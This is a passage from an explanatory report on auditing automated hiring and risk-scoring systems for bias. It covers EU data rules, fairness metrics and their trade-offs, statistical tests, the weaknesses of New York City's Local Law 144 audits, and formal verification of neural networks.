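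The AI Act originally provided such a basis only for developers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended it, in a new Article 4a, to deployers and to the developers of other AI systems and models. The extension permits these companies to test for bias but does not require them to. They may use the data only where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the Commission had proposed that the use need only be "necessary", but legislators restored the stricter test.

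Strict necessity means that a company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective, and it must record why. The screener's developer could explain that invented applicants can't reveal real selection rates. The company must also secure the data, limit who sees it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion may prevent a later auditor from repeating the analysis, which is a good reason to keep the anonymous totals for each group.

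Article 4a also bars other parties from receiving or otherwise accessing the data, which complicates outside audits. The article does not specify whether a contractor working under the developer's instructions counts as another party, and an auditor who takes the developer's instructions is hardly independent anyway. The auditor can write the test on mock data and have the developer run it on the real records and return only the totals, but must then trust the developer to run it honestly. Another option is to recruit volunteers who give the auditor explicit consent, though this has the selection problem described above.

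### What to write down before seeing the results

The screener's trial shows why the criteria must come first. Its impact ratio is exactly 0.80, so it passes the four-fifths rule, under which only ratios below 0.8 are evidence of adverse impact. But its gap in selection rates is 10 percentage points, so it fails a 5-point limit.

Small decisions about data can also change the audit's result. If the auditor drops one rejected man because his file is incomplete, the ratio falls to 0.796 and the screener fails the four-fifths rule. Dropping one rejected woman instead raises it to 0.804.

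Before the test, the auditor should therefore write down and date:

- the model version, the threshold and the instructions to recruiters
- the groups to compare, the source of the demographic data and the treatment of missing answers
- the measure, the limit and the reason for choosing them
- the number of applicants and the rule for stopping
- what happens after a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result, and who may publish it

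The plan needs a stopping rule because if an auditor keeps adding applicants until the screener passes, the pass may be due to chance. The plan should also say what an inconclusive result means, or the developer can present one as a pass. Inconclusive results are common near the limit. In 20 audits of the income model with the 9.2-point gap, Pitsiorlas and colleagues found a violation 15 times and reached no conclusion 5 times, although each audit could use up to 4,000 people. The screener's trial has a similar gap and only 400 applicants.

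An auditor may still have good reason to change the plan, such as finding duplicates in the old applications. The report should then give the original plan, the change, the reason for it and the result under both versions.

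## Measuring differences between groups

An audit plan has to name a fairness measure because a system can pass under one measure and fail under another. In hiring, for example, some measures compare groups among all applicants, while others compare only applicants who could do the job or only those the system selected.

Most of these measures require the auditor to know who is suitable. Suppose the employer somehow learned that 100 of the 200 men in the hiring screener's trial could do the job well, and 80 of the 200 women. These shares, 0.5 and 0.4, are the groups' base rates. The screener selected 100 men and 80 women, but not always the suitable ones:

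| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and selected (true positives) | 70 | 56 |
| Unsuitable but selected (false positives) | 30 | 24 |
| Suitable but rejected (false negatives) | 30 | 24 |
| Unsuitable and rejected (true negatives) | 70 | 96 |

### Five definitions of group fairness

In the formulas below, P(selected | woman) means the share of women whom the screener selects.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

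P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man)

The screener fails this measure, with 0.40 against 0.50. The measure protects a group's share of the opportunities. An auditor can check it without knowing who is suitable, which helps when the only evidence of suitability is the opinion of past managers. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. An employer could meet the requirement by selecting the same proportion of men and women but choosing suitable men and unsuitable women. And when base rates differ, the requirement rules out even a perfect screener, which here would select the 100 suitable men and 80 suitable women.

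Equal opportunity, which the same paper proposed, compares only suitable people:

P(selected | suitable woman) = P(selected | suitable man)

This share is the true positive rate. It is 56/80 for women and 70/100 for men, or 0.70 for both, so the screener passes. The measure protects qualified people from being overlooked because of their group.

Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and also an equal false positive rate, the share of unsuitable people whom the screener selects:

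P(selected | unsuitable woman) = P(selected | unsuitable man)

The screener fails equalized odds because it selects 20% of unsuitable women (24 of 120) and 30% of unsuitable men (30 of 100). Equalized odds requires equal error rates for both groups, including errors in their favour. Hardt and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate model always passes, so a developer can meet the requirement by collecting better data and making more accurate predictions for everyone.

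Predictive parity looks at the people the screener selected:

P(suitable | selected woman) = P(suitable | selected man)

This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. It is 0.70 for both groups, so the screener satisfies predictive parity, and a recruiter has no reason to trust a woman's selection less than a man's.

Calibration applies the same idea to every score s instead of to one threshold:

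P(suitable | score s, woman) = P(suitable | score s, man)

Calibration matters most when people read the score itself, as judges did with COMPAS. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because most of the selected members of one group may score just above the threshold while those of the other score much higher.

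A hiring auditor can rarely use the last four measures before launch, because the employer finds out how well applicants perform only if it hires them. Experienced recruiters could rate the test applications without seeing names or scores, but the audit would treat the recruiters' prejudices as the truth. This is a practical reason hiring audits usually rely on selection rates.

Auditors also choose between a ratio and a difference. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the impact ratio for selection rates and the "equal opportunity difference", which subtracts one group's true positive rate from the other's. The choice matters when selection is rare. If an employer interviews 2% of men and 1% of women, the ratio of 0.5 looks alarming, but the difference is only one percentage point.

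### The impact ratio and its uncertainty

The screener's impact ratio of 0.80 only just meets the four-fifths rule, which US agencies set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). (The formula that computer scientists took from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) counts a ratio of exactly 0.8 as a violation.)

The rule takes no account of chance, so auditors usually add a test of statistical significance. The two-proportion test asks how surprising the gap would be if the screener really selected men and women at the same rate. The best estimate of that common rate is 180/400, or 0.45. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is then

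√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0497

Dividing the gap by the standard error gives z = 0.10/0.0497 ≈ 2.01. Chance alone would produce a z beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, so the gap is significant at the 5% level.

The auditor can also calculate a range of plausible values for the ratio, usually by working with its logarithm. The natural logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223, and its standard error is √(0.6/80 + 0.5/100) ≈ 0.112. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to ratios gives a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 0.996.

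The two checks disagree because the four-fifths rule measures whether the gap in this sample is large, while the significance test looks for any gap, even a tiny one, beyond this sample. The interval is more informative than either. It barely excludes equal treatment and includes ratios far below 0.8, so the screener's 0.80 does not prove that the true ratio meets the rule.

With the same selection rates, the sample size decides the result of the test:

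| Applicants per group | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.40 to 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 0.59 to 1.09 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 2.01 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.80 | 6.36 | 0.75 to 0.86 |

Small samples also make the four-fifths rule unreliable on its own. If a screener truly selects half of each group, an audit of 20 men and 20 women will still find a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 about 46% of the time. With 200 of each, that falls to about 3%. The simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* also produced many false alarms where the groups did not differ, and adding a significance test removed many of them. In very large samples, however, a significance test can flag trivial differences. With 20,000 applicants in each group, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 49% is statistically significant,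 although few people would call a ratio of 0.98 a serious disparity.

The federal guidelines address both problems. A smaller gap may still count if it is significant in "both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reproduces a passage that also lets the agencies consider results from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere when the numbers are too small. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review. The arithmetic would remain useful without them, and New York City's rule has its own definition of the impact ratio.

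Some researchers report adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also significant. This prevents false alarms, but it gives developers a reason to test few people, since small samples seldom yield significant results. An auditor can remove that incentive by requiring the ratio's whole confidence interval to lie above 0.8. The screener would not meet this requirement. Even a screener that selected exactly half of each group would have to be tested on about 155 men and 155 women to pass.

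The auditor should work out the sample size before the test. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, a trial with 200 people in each group has about an even chance of finding a statistically significant gap. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 390 people in each group. If the gap is 5 points, the same 80% chance takes nearly 1,600 in each group.

### Why the definitions conflict

The screener met predictive parity and equal opportunity, but its false positive rates differed between groups. No adjustment could have equalized those rates while still meeting the other two criteria, because the rates behind all three depend on one another.

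Take a group of N people with base rate p. It has pN suitable members, and the screener selects all of them except the share it wrongly rejects, the false negative rate (FNR). True positives therefore number pN × (1 − FNR). By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N unsuitable members gives the false positive rate (FPR):

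FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova published this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are equal, so any difference in base rates produces a difference in FPR. With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, the FPR is 0.30 at a base rate of 0.5 and about 0.13 at a base rate of 0.3. Groups with the same PPV and FNR can have equal FPRs only if their base rates are equal or the screener never selects an unsuitable person.

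A developer can choose which rate to leave unequal, but every choice disadvantages someone. To lower the men's false positive rate to the women's 0.20 while keeping PPV at 0.70 for both, the screener would have to reject about 53 of the 100 suitable men, up from 30. Alternatively, it could select 12 more unsuitable women, which would raise the women's false positive rate to the men's 0.30. The women's PPV would then fall to 0.61, giving recruiters some reason to discount a woman's selection.

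Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They wanted three properties:

- Among people with a given score, the share who are suitable equals that score, in each group (a strict form of calibration).
- Suitable people have the same average score, y, in both groups.
- Unsuitable people have the same average score, x, in both groups.

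Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. This means py + (1 − p)x = p, where y is the average score of people who have the predicted outcome and x is the average score of those who don't. The equation rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). If two groups have different base rates, they can have the same x and y only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three properties (calibration, equal x and equal y) requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with human judges would not avoid it.

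### What the result means for COMPAS

The company defended COMPAS by arguing, in effect, that the score satisfied predictive parity. Suppose a score had a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups. With the Florida rearrest rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the identity gives false positive rates of about 45% and 28%. Much of the gap that ProPublica found (45% against 23%) would therefore arise in any score of similar accuracy that satisfied the company's definition.

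This explains the gap but doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. Under a simple rule that jails high-risk defendants for a year and releases the rest, Chouldechova's analysis implies that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not. Giving up predictive parity could reduce that difference, and Chouldechova considers this preferable in at least some cases. Equalizing the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Letting PPV differ by as little as 0.05 allows many more combinations of error rates.

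Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often, the base rates and every measure that depends on them are wrong.

Despite the impossibility result, some measures are better than others for a given use, and an auditor can choose by asking who each mistake harms. In criminal justice, a false positive puts a harmless defendant in jail, which is a strong reason to compare false positive rates. In hiring, the worse mistake for an applicant is to be rejected when suitable, so equal opportunity is a better choice if the auditor has trustworthy data on suitability.

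### Small groups and many comparisons

A system can treat women and Black applicants acceptably as groups and still treat Black women badly. The face-analysis tests showed this kind of gap when researchers combined sex with skin tone. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, reports that in New York City's published audits, every impact ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone.

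Combining attributes such as race and sex leaves few people in each group. Suppose 20 of the screener's 200 women are Black and it selects 7 of them, a rate of 35%. If it selects 90 of 180 white men, or 50%, the impact ratio for Black women is 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 1.29. These data are consistent with both severe discrimination against Black women and a modest advantage for them. A tiny group can also distort everyone else's results, because the impact ratio uses the highest selection rate as its benchmark. If the screener happens to select 4 of 5 people in one group, the benchmark becomes 80% and the white men's impact ratio is 0.63.

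Pooling data from different jobs avoids small samples but can hide a disparity. Suppose the 400 applicants had applied for two jobs, with 100 men and 100 women for each. For one job the screener selects 60 men and 30 women, and for the other 40 men and 50 women. The totals are still 100 men and 80 women, but women applying for the first job have an impact ratio of 0.50.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found this in about 4 million real applications for 1,746 positions, all screened by pymetrics, the company whose paid audit had drawn an open letter. The data agreement barred pymetrics from editing or vetoing the research. Among applicants who stated their race, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, 17.6% had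 a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a significant gap. The company says it tries to remove bias from each model it builds, so this is also evidence that a test during development can miss disparities among the people who later apply.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant results by luck. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, z would have to exceed about 3.0, so the screener's 2.01 would no longer be significant.

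Bommasani and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. For each of the m results, the auditor calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, then ranks the results from the lowest probability to the highest. The auditor finds the last result whose probability is at most 5% × k/m, where k is its rank, and flags it and every result ranked before it. This reduced the share of positions flagged for adverse impact from 17.6% to 10.6% for Black applicants, and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Hispanic applicants. Most of the apparent cases for Black applicants remained after the correction, but most of those for Hispanic applicants could have been due to chance.

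Corrections also hide some real disparities, which benefits a developer that hopes to find none. The researchers add that uncorrected results may matter just as much in enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate particular employers. An auditor should name the few most important comparisons in advance, then report both corrected and uncorrected results for the rest. A low ratio for a small group is a reason to collect more data, even if the gap is not statistically significant.

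### Choosing which cases to submit

The calculations so far assume a random sample of applicants. If the developer limits or charges for queries, the auditor may learn more by choosing each case based on the previous answers. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, worked out how many queries this can save when estimating the gap in selection rates.

Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to estimate the gap to within ε, so an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many queries. An auditor who knows what kind of formula the model uses may need fewer queries by choosing them instead of sampling at random. Suppose the screener multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and selects everyone whose total reaches a threshold. The auditor can vary one input at a time, halving the range at each step, to find the value at which the decision changes.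 After doing this for every input, the auditor knows where the boundary between selection and rejection lies and can calculate each group's selection rate from existing applicant data without further queries.

The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs in the formula. With 20 inputs and a target precision of 1 percentage point, the procedure needs about 1,200 queries, while random sampling at the screener's selection rates needs about 38,000 for 95% confidence. For a target of 5 points, the procedure needs about 1,050 and random sampling about 1,500, so the procedure mainly helps audits that need high precision.

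The guarantee of fewer queries holds only if each group's inputs follow a bell curve. Some of the queries would also describe applicants who could not exist, and a real product might refuse to score them. Yan and Zhang also proved that for sufficiently flexible kinds of model, no method can do much better than random sampling in the worst case, so an auditor of a large neural network can't count on needing fewer queries.

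Choosing queries carefully can also limit manipulation after an audit, when a company could switch to a model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries but different answers to everyone else. Yan and Zhang call an estimate "manipulation-proof" if it would remain accurate for every model of the known kind that agrees with the recorded answers. Getting such an estimate can require far more queries than estimating the gap once. They tested their method on simple models trained on COMPAS data and on student records, using 20 to 120 queries. At every budget, it left less room for such a switch than random sampling did. The better of the two methods that choose their queries generally estimated the gap more accurately than random sampling, but which one was better varied. Yan and Zhang studied only demographic parity and left measures that depend on true outcomes, such as equalized odds,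 to future research.

### Cause and justification

No outcome statistic shows why a gap exists. The screener might select 50% of men and 40% of women because it penalises career breaks that have no bearing on the work, or because the job requires a licence that fewer of the female applicants hold. Hardt and colleagues proved that even when the auditor knows who was suitable, systems whose gaps have different causes can produce identical statistics on decisions, outcomes and group membership, though people might judge those systems very differently. To tell the causes apart, the auditor has to examine the inputs and how the model uses them.

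Statistics can't show whether a gap between groups is justified. US law makes employers liable for disparate impact that is unjustified or avoidable, as *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) explains, so a plaintiff who proves a gap has completed only the first of three steps. The employer can respond that the screener validly predicts job performance. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An impact ratio of 0.95 doesn't show that it does, since a screener that picked applicants at random would score about as well.

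An employer with a valid screener can still lose at the third step if it could have used a less harmful alternative. An auditor can look for one by having the developer retrain the screener without data on career breaks. If the women's selection rate rises and the predictions remain about as good, the retrained screener is such an alternative, and *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* suggests that a court might hold the employer liable for not adopting it.

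## What New York's mandatory bias audits revealed

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of their automated hiring tools since July 2023, so outsiders can check how such audits work in practice. Few employers have published audits, and many of those audits can't show whether a particular employer's tool put anyone at a disadvantage. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, rarely looked for violations.

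### Finding the audits

The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them between July 2023 and early November 2024. They searched employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, auditors' websites, and general search engines. Some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies. They had to leave out one report that disappeared before they had saved it properly.

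The final set of 44 bias audit reports came from 31 employers and software vendors. The reports contained 116 separate audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports.

The researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The law doesn't cover software that merely stores applications, and some of those companies may not hire in New York, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure evasion. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a 2024 report, though some of the other renewals may not have been due yet.

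### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices about automated tools from 13.

The researchers could not call the other employers violators, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no visible audit is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. They coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. Such an employer may not use an automated tool at all, or may give the tool's score no more weight than a manager's opinion, in which case the law doesn't apply. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere obscure, sent its notices by email, or completed the audit and decided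 to hide the result.

Two employers that use the same screening tool can therefore have different duties, and applicants can't see how much weight either employer gives its score. The law firm Fisher Phillips calls this a loophole, because employers can properly say that the law doesn't cover them as long as managers play the main part in the decision.

Employers with bad audit results have the strongest reason to use the loophole and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for not publishing at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit could help a plaintiff bring one. The researchers suggest that this freedom to opt out may explain why the published ratios look so good, so those ratios are poor evidence about tools whose audits remain unpublished.

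### What the published ratios show

Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are compatible because each audit report contains many ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of reports that size would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

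Chance alone will produce some low ratios, especially for small groups, so the 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's.

In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio exceeded 1, which should be impossible because the benchmark is the highest group's rate. Most of these came from DCI's audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, where DCI's method of combining data sometimes produced a benchmark other than the highest rate. In other audits, the selection rate in a table did not match the table's own numbers of applicants and selections.

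### Pooled data and test data

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data (records of real applicants), which auditors may pool across employers as well as jobs. Pooling can hide a disparity at a single employer. Suppose five employers use the hiring screener, and each has 200 male and 200 female applicants. Four of them select half of each group, while the fifth selects 100 men and 80 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 48% for women, so the fifth employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.96 even though its own ratio is 0.80.

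Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all of which used HireVue tools, contained results that seemed to come from the same analyses. Legitimate pooling of data across employers could explain this, but an applicant to JetBlue would not know whether the figures described JetBlue's hiring.

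Another 16% of reports used test data. (The researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the remaining 9%.) Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python, which doesn't test the tool at all. About half of any large group will score above the median, so the group's impact ratio will be close to 1 even if the real tool rejects every woman. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

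Some companies drew strong conclusions from this evidence. One audit that used only test data came with a dashboard that showed every result in green. A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

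### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several audits, applicants with missing data outnumbered those with known data. Auditors must report how many applicants have missing data, but they don't have to report how those applicants could change the result.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated this by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If x applicants are unknown, the group's lowest possible selection rate assumes that the tool rejected all of them, and the highest assumes that it selected all of them:

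selected/(applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x)/(applicants + x)

If the hiring screener's trial had included 50 more applicants of unknown sex, all of them women, the women's selection rate would be between 32% (80/250) and 52% (130/250), depending on how many of the 50 were selected. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04. Without the missing data, an auditor could therefore miss a serious disadvantage for women or a slight advantage.

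A ratio well above the limit can stay above it even when some data is missing. If the screener had selected 95 of the 200 women, for a ratio of 0.95, the lower bound would stay above 0.8 with up to 37 unknown applicants. At the screener's actual ratio of 0.80, one unknown applicant is enough to push the lower bound below 0.8.

With this method, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The assumption also has an extreme effect on very small groups, such as Native Hawaiians, because adding even a few missing applicants could change their ratio to almost any value.

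The share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. In the screener's case, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would be women, and the women's impact ratio would lie between 0.71 and 0.93 if the men's rate stayed at 50%. Based on earlier work on demographic data, the researchers thought this assumption was also unlikely to hold, because people who withhold their race or sex may differ from those who give it. Both percentages count every ratio that could be below 0.8, whether or not it is.

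The researchers suggest that auditors narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. This may not help much. If the screener selected 20 of the 50, those 20 could all be men and the 30 it rejected could all be women, which still gives a ratio of 0.64. Getting more applicants to answer the question would help more.

### The state Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the enforcement system "ineffective".

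The city agency found one problem in 32 companies' published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Both write for DCI, which sells these audits and benefits if employers fear enforcement. The agency did not use its enforcement workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office.

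The agency chose the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of them had published an audit, so the agency could not use this review to find employers that had failed to publish a required one.

The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violators, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% went to the wrong place, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. According to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), the agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period the audit covered. That count is weak evidence of how many employers broke the law, because calls were misrouted and applicants rarely know how an employer uses a tool.

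Six months earlier, then-Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga had given the City Council part of the explanation. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to acquire that expertise when the law passed. She promised to continue an "education-first approach".

In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. Its claim about non-compliance is hard to believe, because it wasn't looking for violations and so would have little evidence of them. The agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer filing instructions, staff training, better records of complaints, technical help with reviews, and monitoring of the yearly audit requirement.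 But it resisted proposals to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, and to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

### Enforcement in 2026

The agency has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, among other software, before the agency contacts them. Still, the city does not appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144 in 2026, and much of Levine's early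 work has concerned prices and subscriptions.

In May, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the agency. The office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement, but could not impose penalties.

### Which repairs address which faults

Some of these failures come from the statute or the city's rule for applying it, some from the auditors, and some from the agency. Most of the fixes below come from Gerchick and colleagues' ten recommendations or from the Comptroller.

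| Fault | Where it lies | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | Statute and rule | State bills that would also cover tools when managers play the main part |
| Audits leave out age and disability | Statute | Require results for more groups |
| Pooled data hide one employer's results | Rule | Disclose where the data came from and how the auditor combined them |
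| Auditors compare scores with the median, not the employer's threshold | Rule | Report disparities across the whole range of scores |
| Missing race or sex data could change the result | Rule and auditors | Publish bounds, and results for the unknown applicants |
| Test data do not reflect the tool | Auditors, and a rule with no standard | Set clear requirements for the data |
| Auditors and vendors make claims that the data do not support | Auditors and vendors | Publish guidelines for reaching a conclusion |
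| Audits are hard to find and easy to overwrite | Statute and rule | Keep every audit in a central public archive |
| The agency mishandles complaints and misses faults in audits | Enforcement | Train staff, track complaints and use technical experts |
| The agency does not look for employers that publish nothing | Enforcement | Follow leads from research and other agencies' cases |

The agency wrote the rule, so it could fix several of these faults without waiting for the City Council. It could also search for violators now. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had that power and rarely used it.

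A central archive would make published audits easier to compare but would not end null compliance, because employers that believe they are exempt would still file nothing. The city could require these employers to register their tools and explain why they consider themselves exempt, as the EU's AI Act requires of developers that claim their systems are not high-risk. The state bills would narrow the exemption and let rejected applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

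Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to register a compliant audit with the agency before they start using a tool. This would give the agency a list to check and make it harder to put off the audit until after launch. But more audits would then have to rely on test data, and unless the city first sets standards for that data, an employer could meet the requirement with random numbers.

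## How formal verification proves a property of a model

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, while a statistical test covers only the inputs sampled. This matters most when a fault affects few inputs. Suppose a hiring screener accepts from 0 to 10 years of experience, and an applicant's recorded sex changes the decision only between 5 and 6 years. An auditor submits 20 pairs of applications, each pair with a random amount of experience and identical except for sex. The auditor has a 12% chance of missing the fault. If the faulty range were a hundredth as wide, an auditor who submitted 1,000 pairs would still have a 37% chance of missing it. A proof can rule out such a fault, but only for the specified property and inputs.

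### The model, the specification and the verifier

A trained neural network is a fixed formula made of many units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function in verification research is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves a positive total z unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

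The specification states what the formula must do and for which inputs. According to Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, it usually has this form:

if x is in the input set, then f(x) is in the set of acceptable outputs

Researchers study robustness more than any other property. For this property, the input set contains every input within a small distance of one example, and the only acceptable output is that example's label. Verifying fairness requires comparing two runs of the same model, one for a man and one for an otherwise identical woman.

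Until recently, the standard specification language, VNN-LIB, could not directly express a comparison between runs of the same model. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output. Researchers worked around this by merging copies of a model into a single file, so the file they verified differed from the one in use. Version 2.0, announced on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025, lets a specification refer to several runs of one model and state the number format.

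The third part is the verifier, a program that searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on that input. If it shows that no counterexample can exist, it has proved the property. If it runs out of time or its approximations are too rough to decide, it returns "unknown", which an auditor should never record as a pass.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines the two qualities that matter in a verifier. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, while one that tries some inputs and answers "true" if none fails is complete but unsound.

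Soundness matters more than completeness in an audit, because an unsound verifier can approve a faulty model, while an incomplete one can only fail to give an answer. The field's annual competition scores entrants accordingly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. SobolBox, an entrant that relies on sampling and does not claim to be sound, had 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, had none.

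### A screener small enough to verify by hand

Let x be years of experience, from 0 to 10, and let a be recorded sex, 0 for a man and 1 for a woman. This toy version of the screener has one hidden unit:

h = max(0, x − 4 − a)

It selects the applicant if h is at least 1. The property to prove is that changing a never changes the decision.

A person can see from the formula that a man needs five years of experience and a woman needs six. A formula with thousands of units is too large to read this way, so a verifier works with bounds. For x from 0 to 10, a man's x − 4 lies between −4 and 6, so his h lies between 0 and 6. A woman's h lies between 0 and 5. Both intervals include values above and below 1, so these bounds neither prove nor disprove the property.

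Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use a simple rule for such pairs of intervals. If both lie on the same side of the threshold, the model is fair for that whole range of inputs. If they lie on opposite sides, every input in the range is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier splits the range and tries again. Applied to the toy, the rule gives these results:

| Experience | h for a man | h for a woman | Result |
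|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 5 | Undecided |
| 7 to 10 | 3 to 6 | 2 to 5 | Fair (selects both) |
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | Fair (rejects both) |
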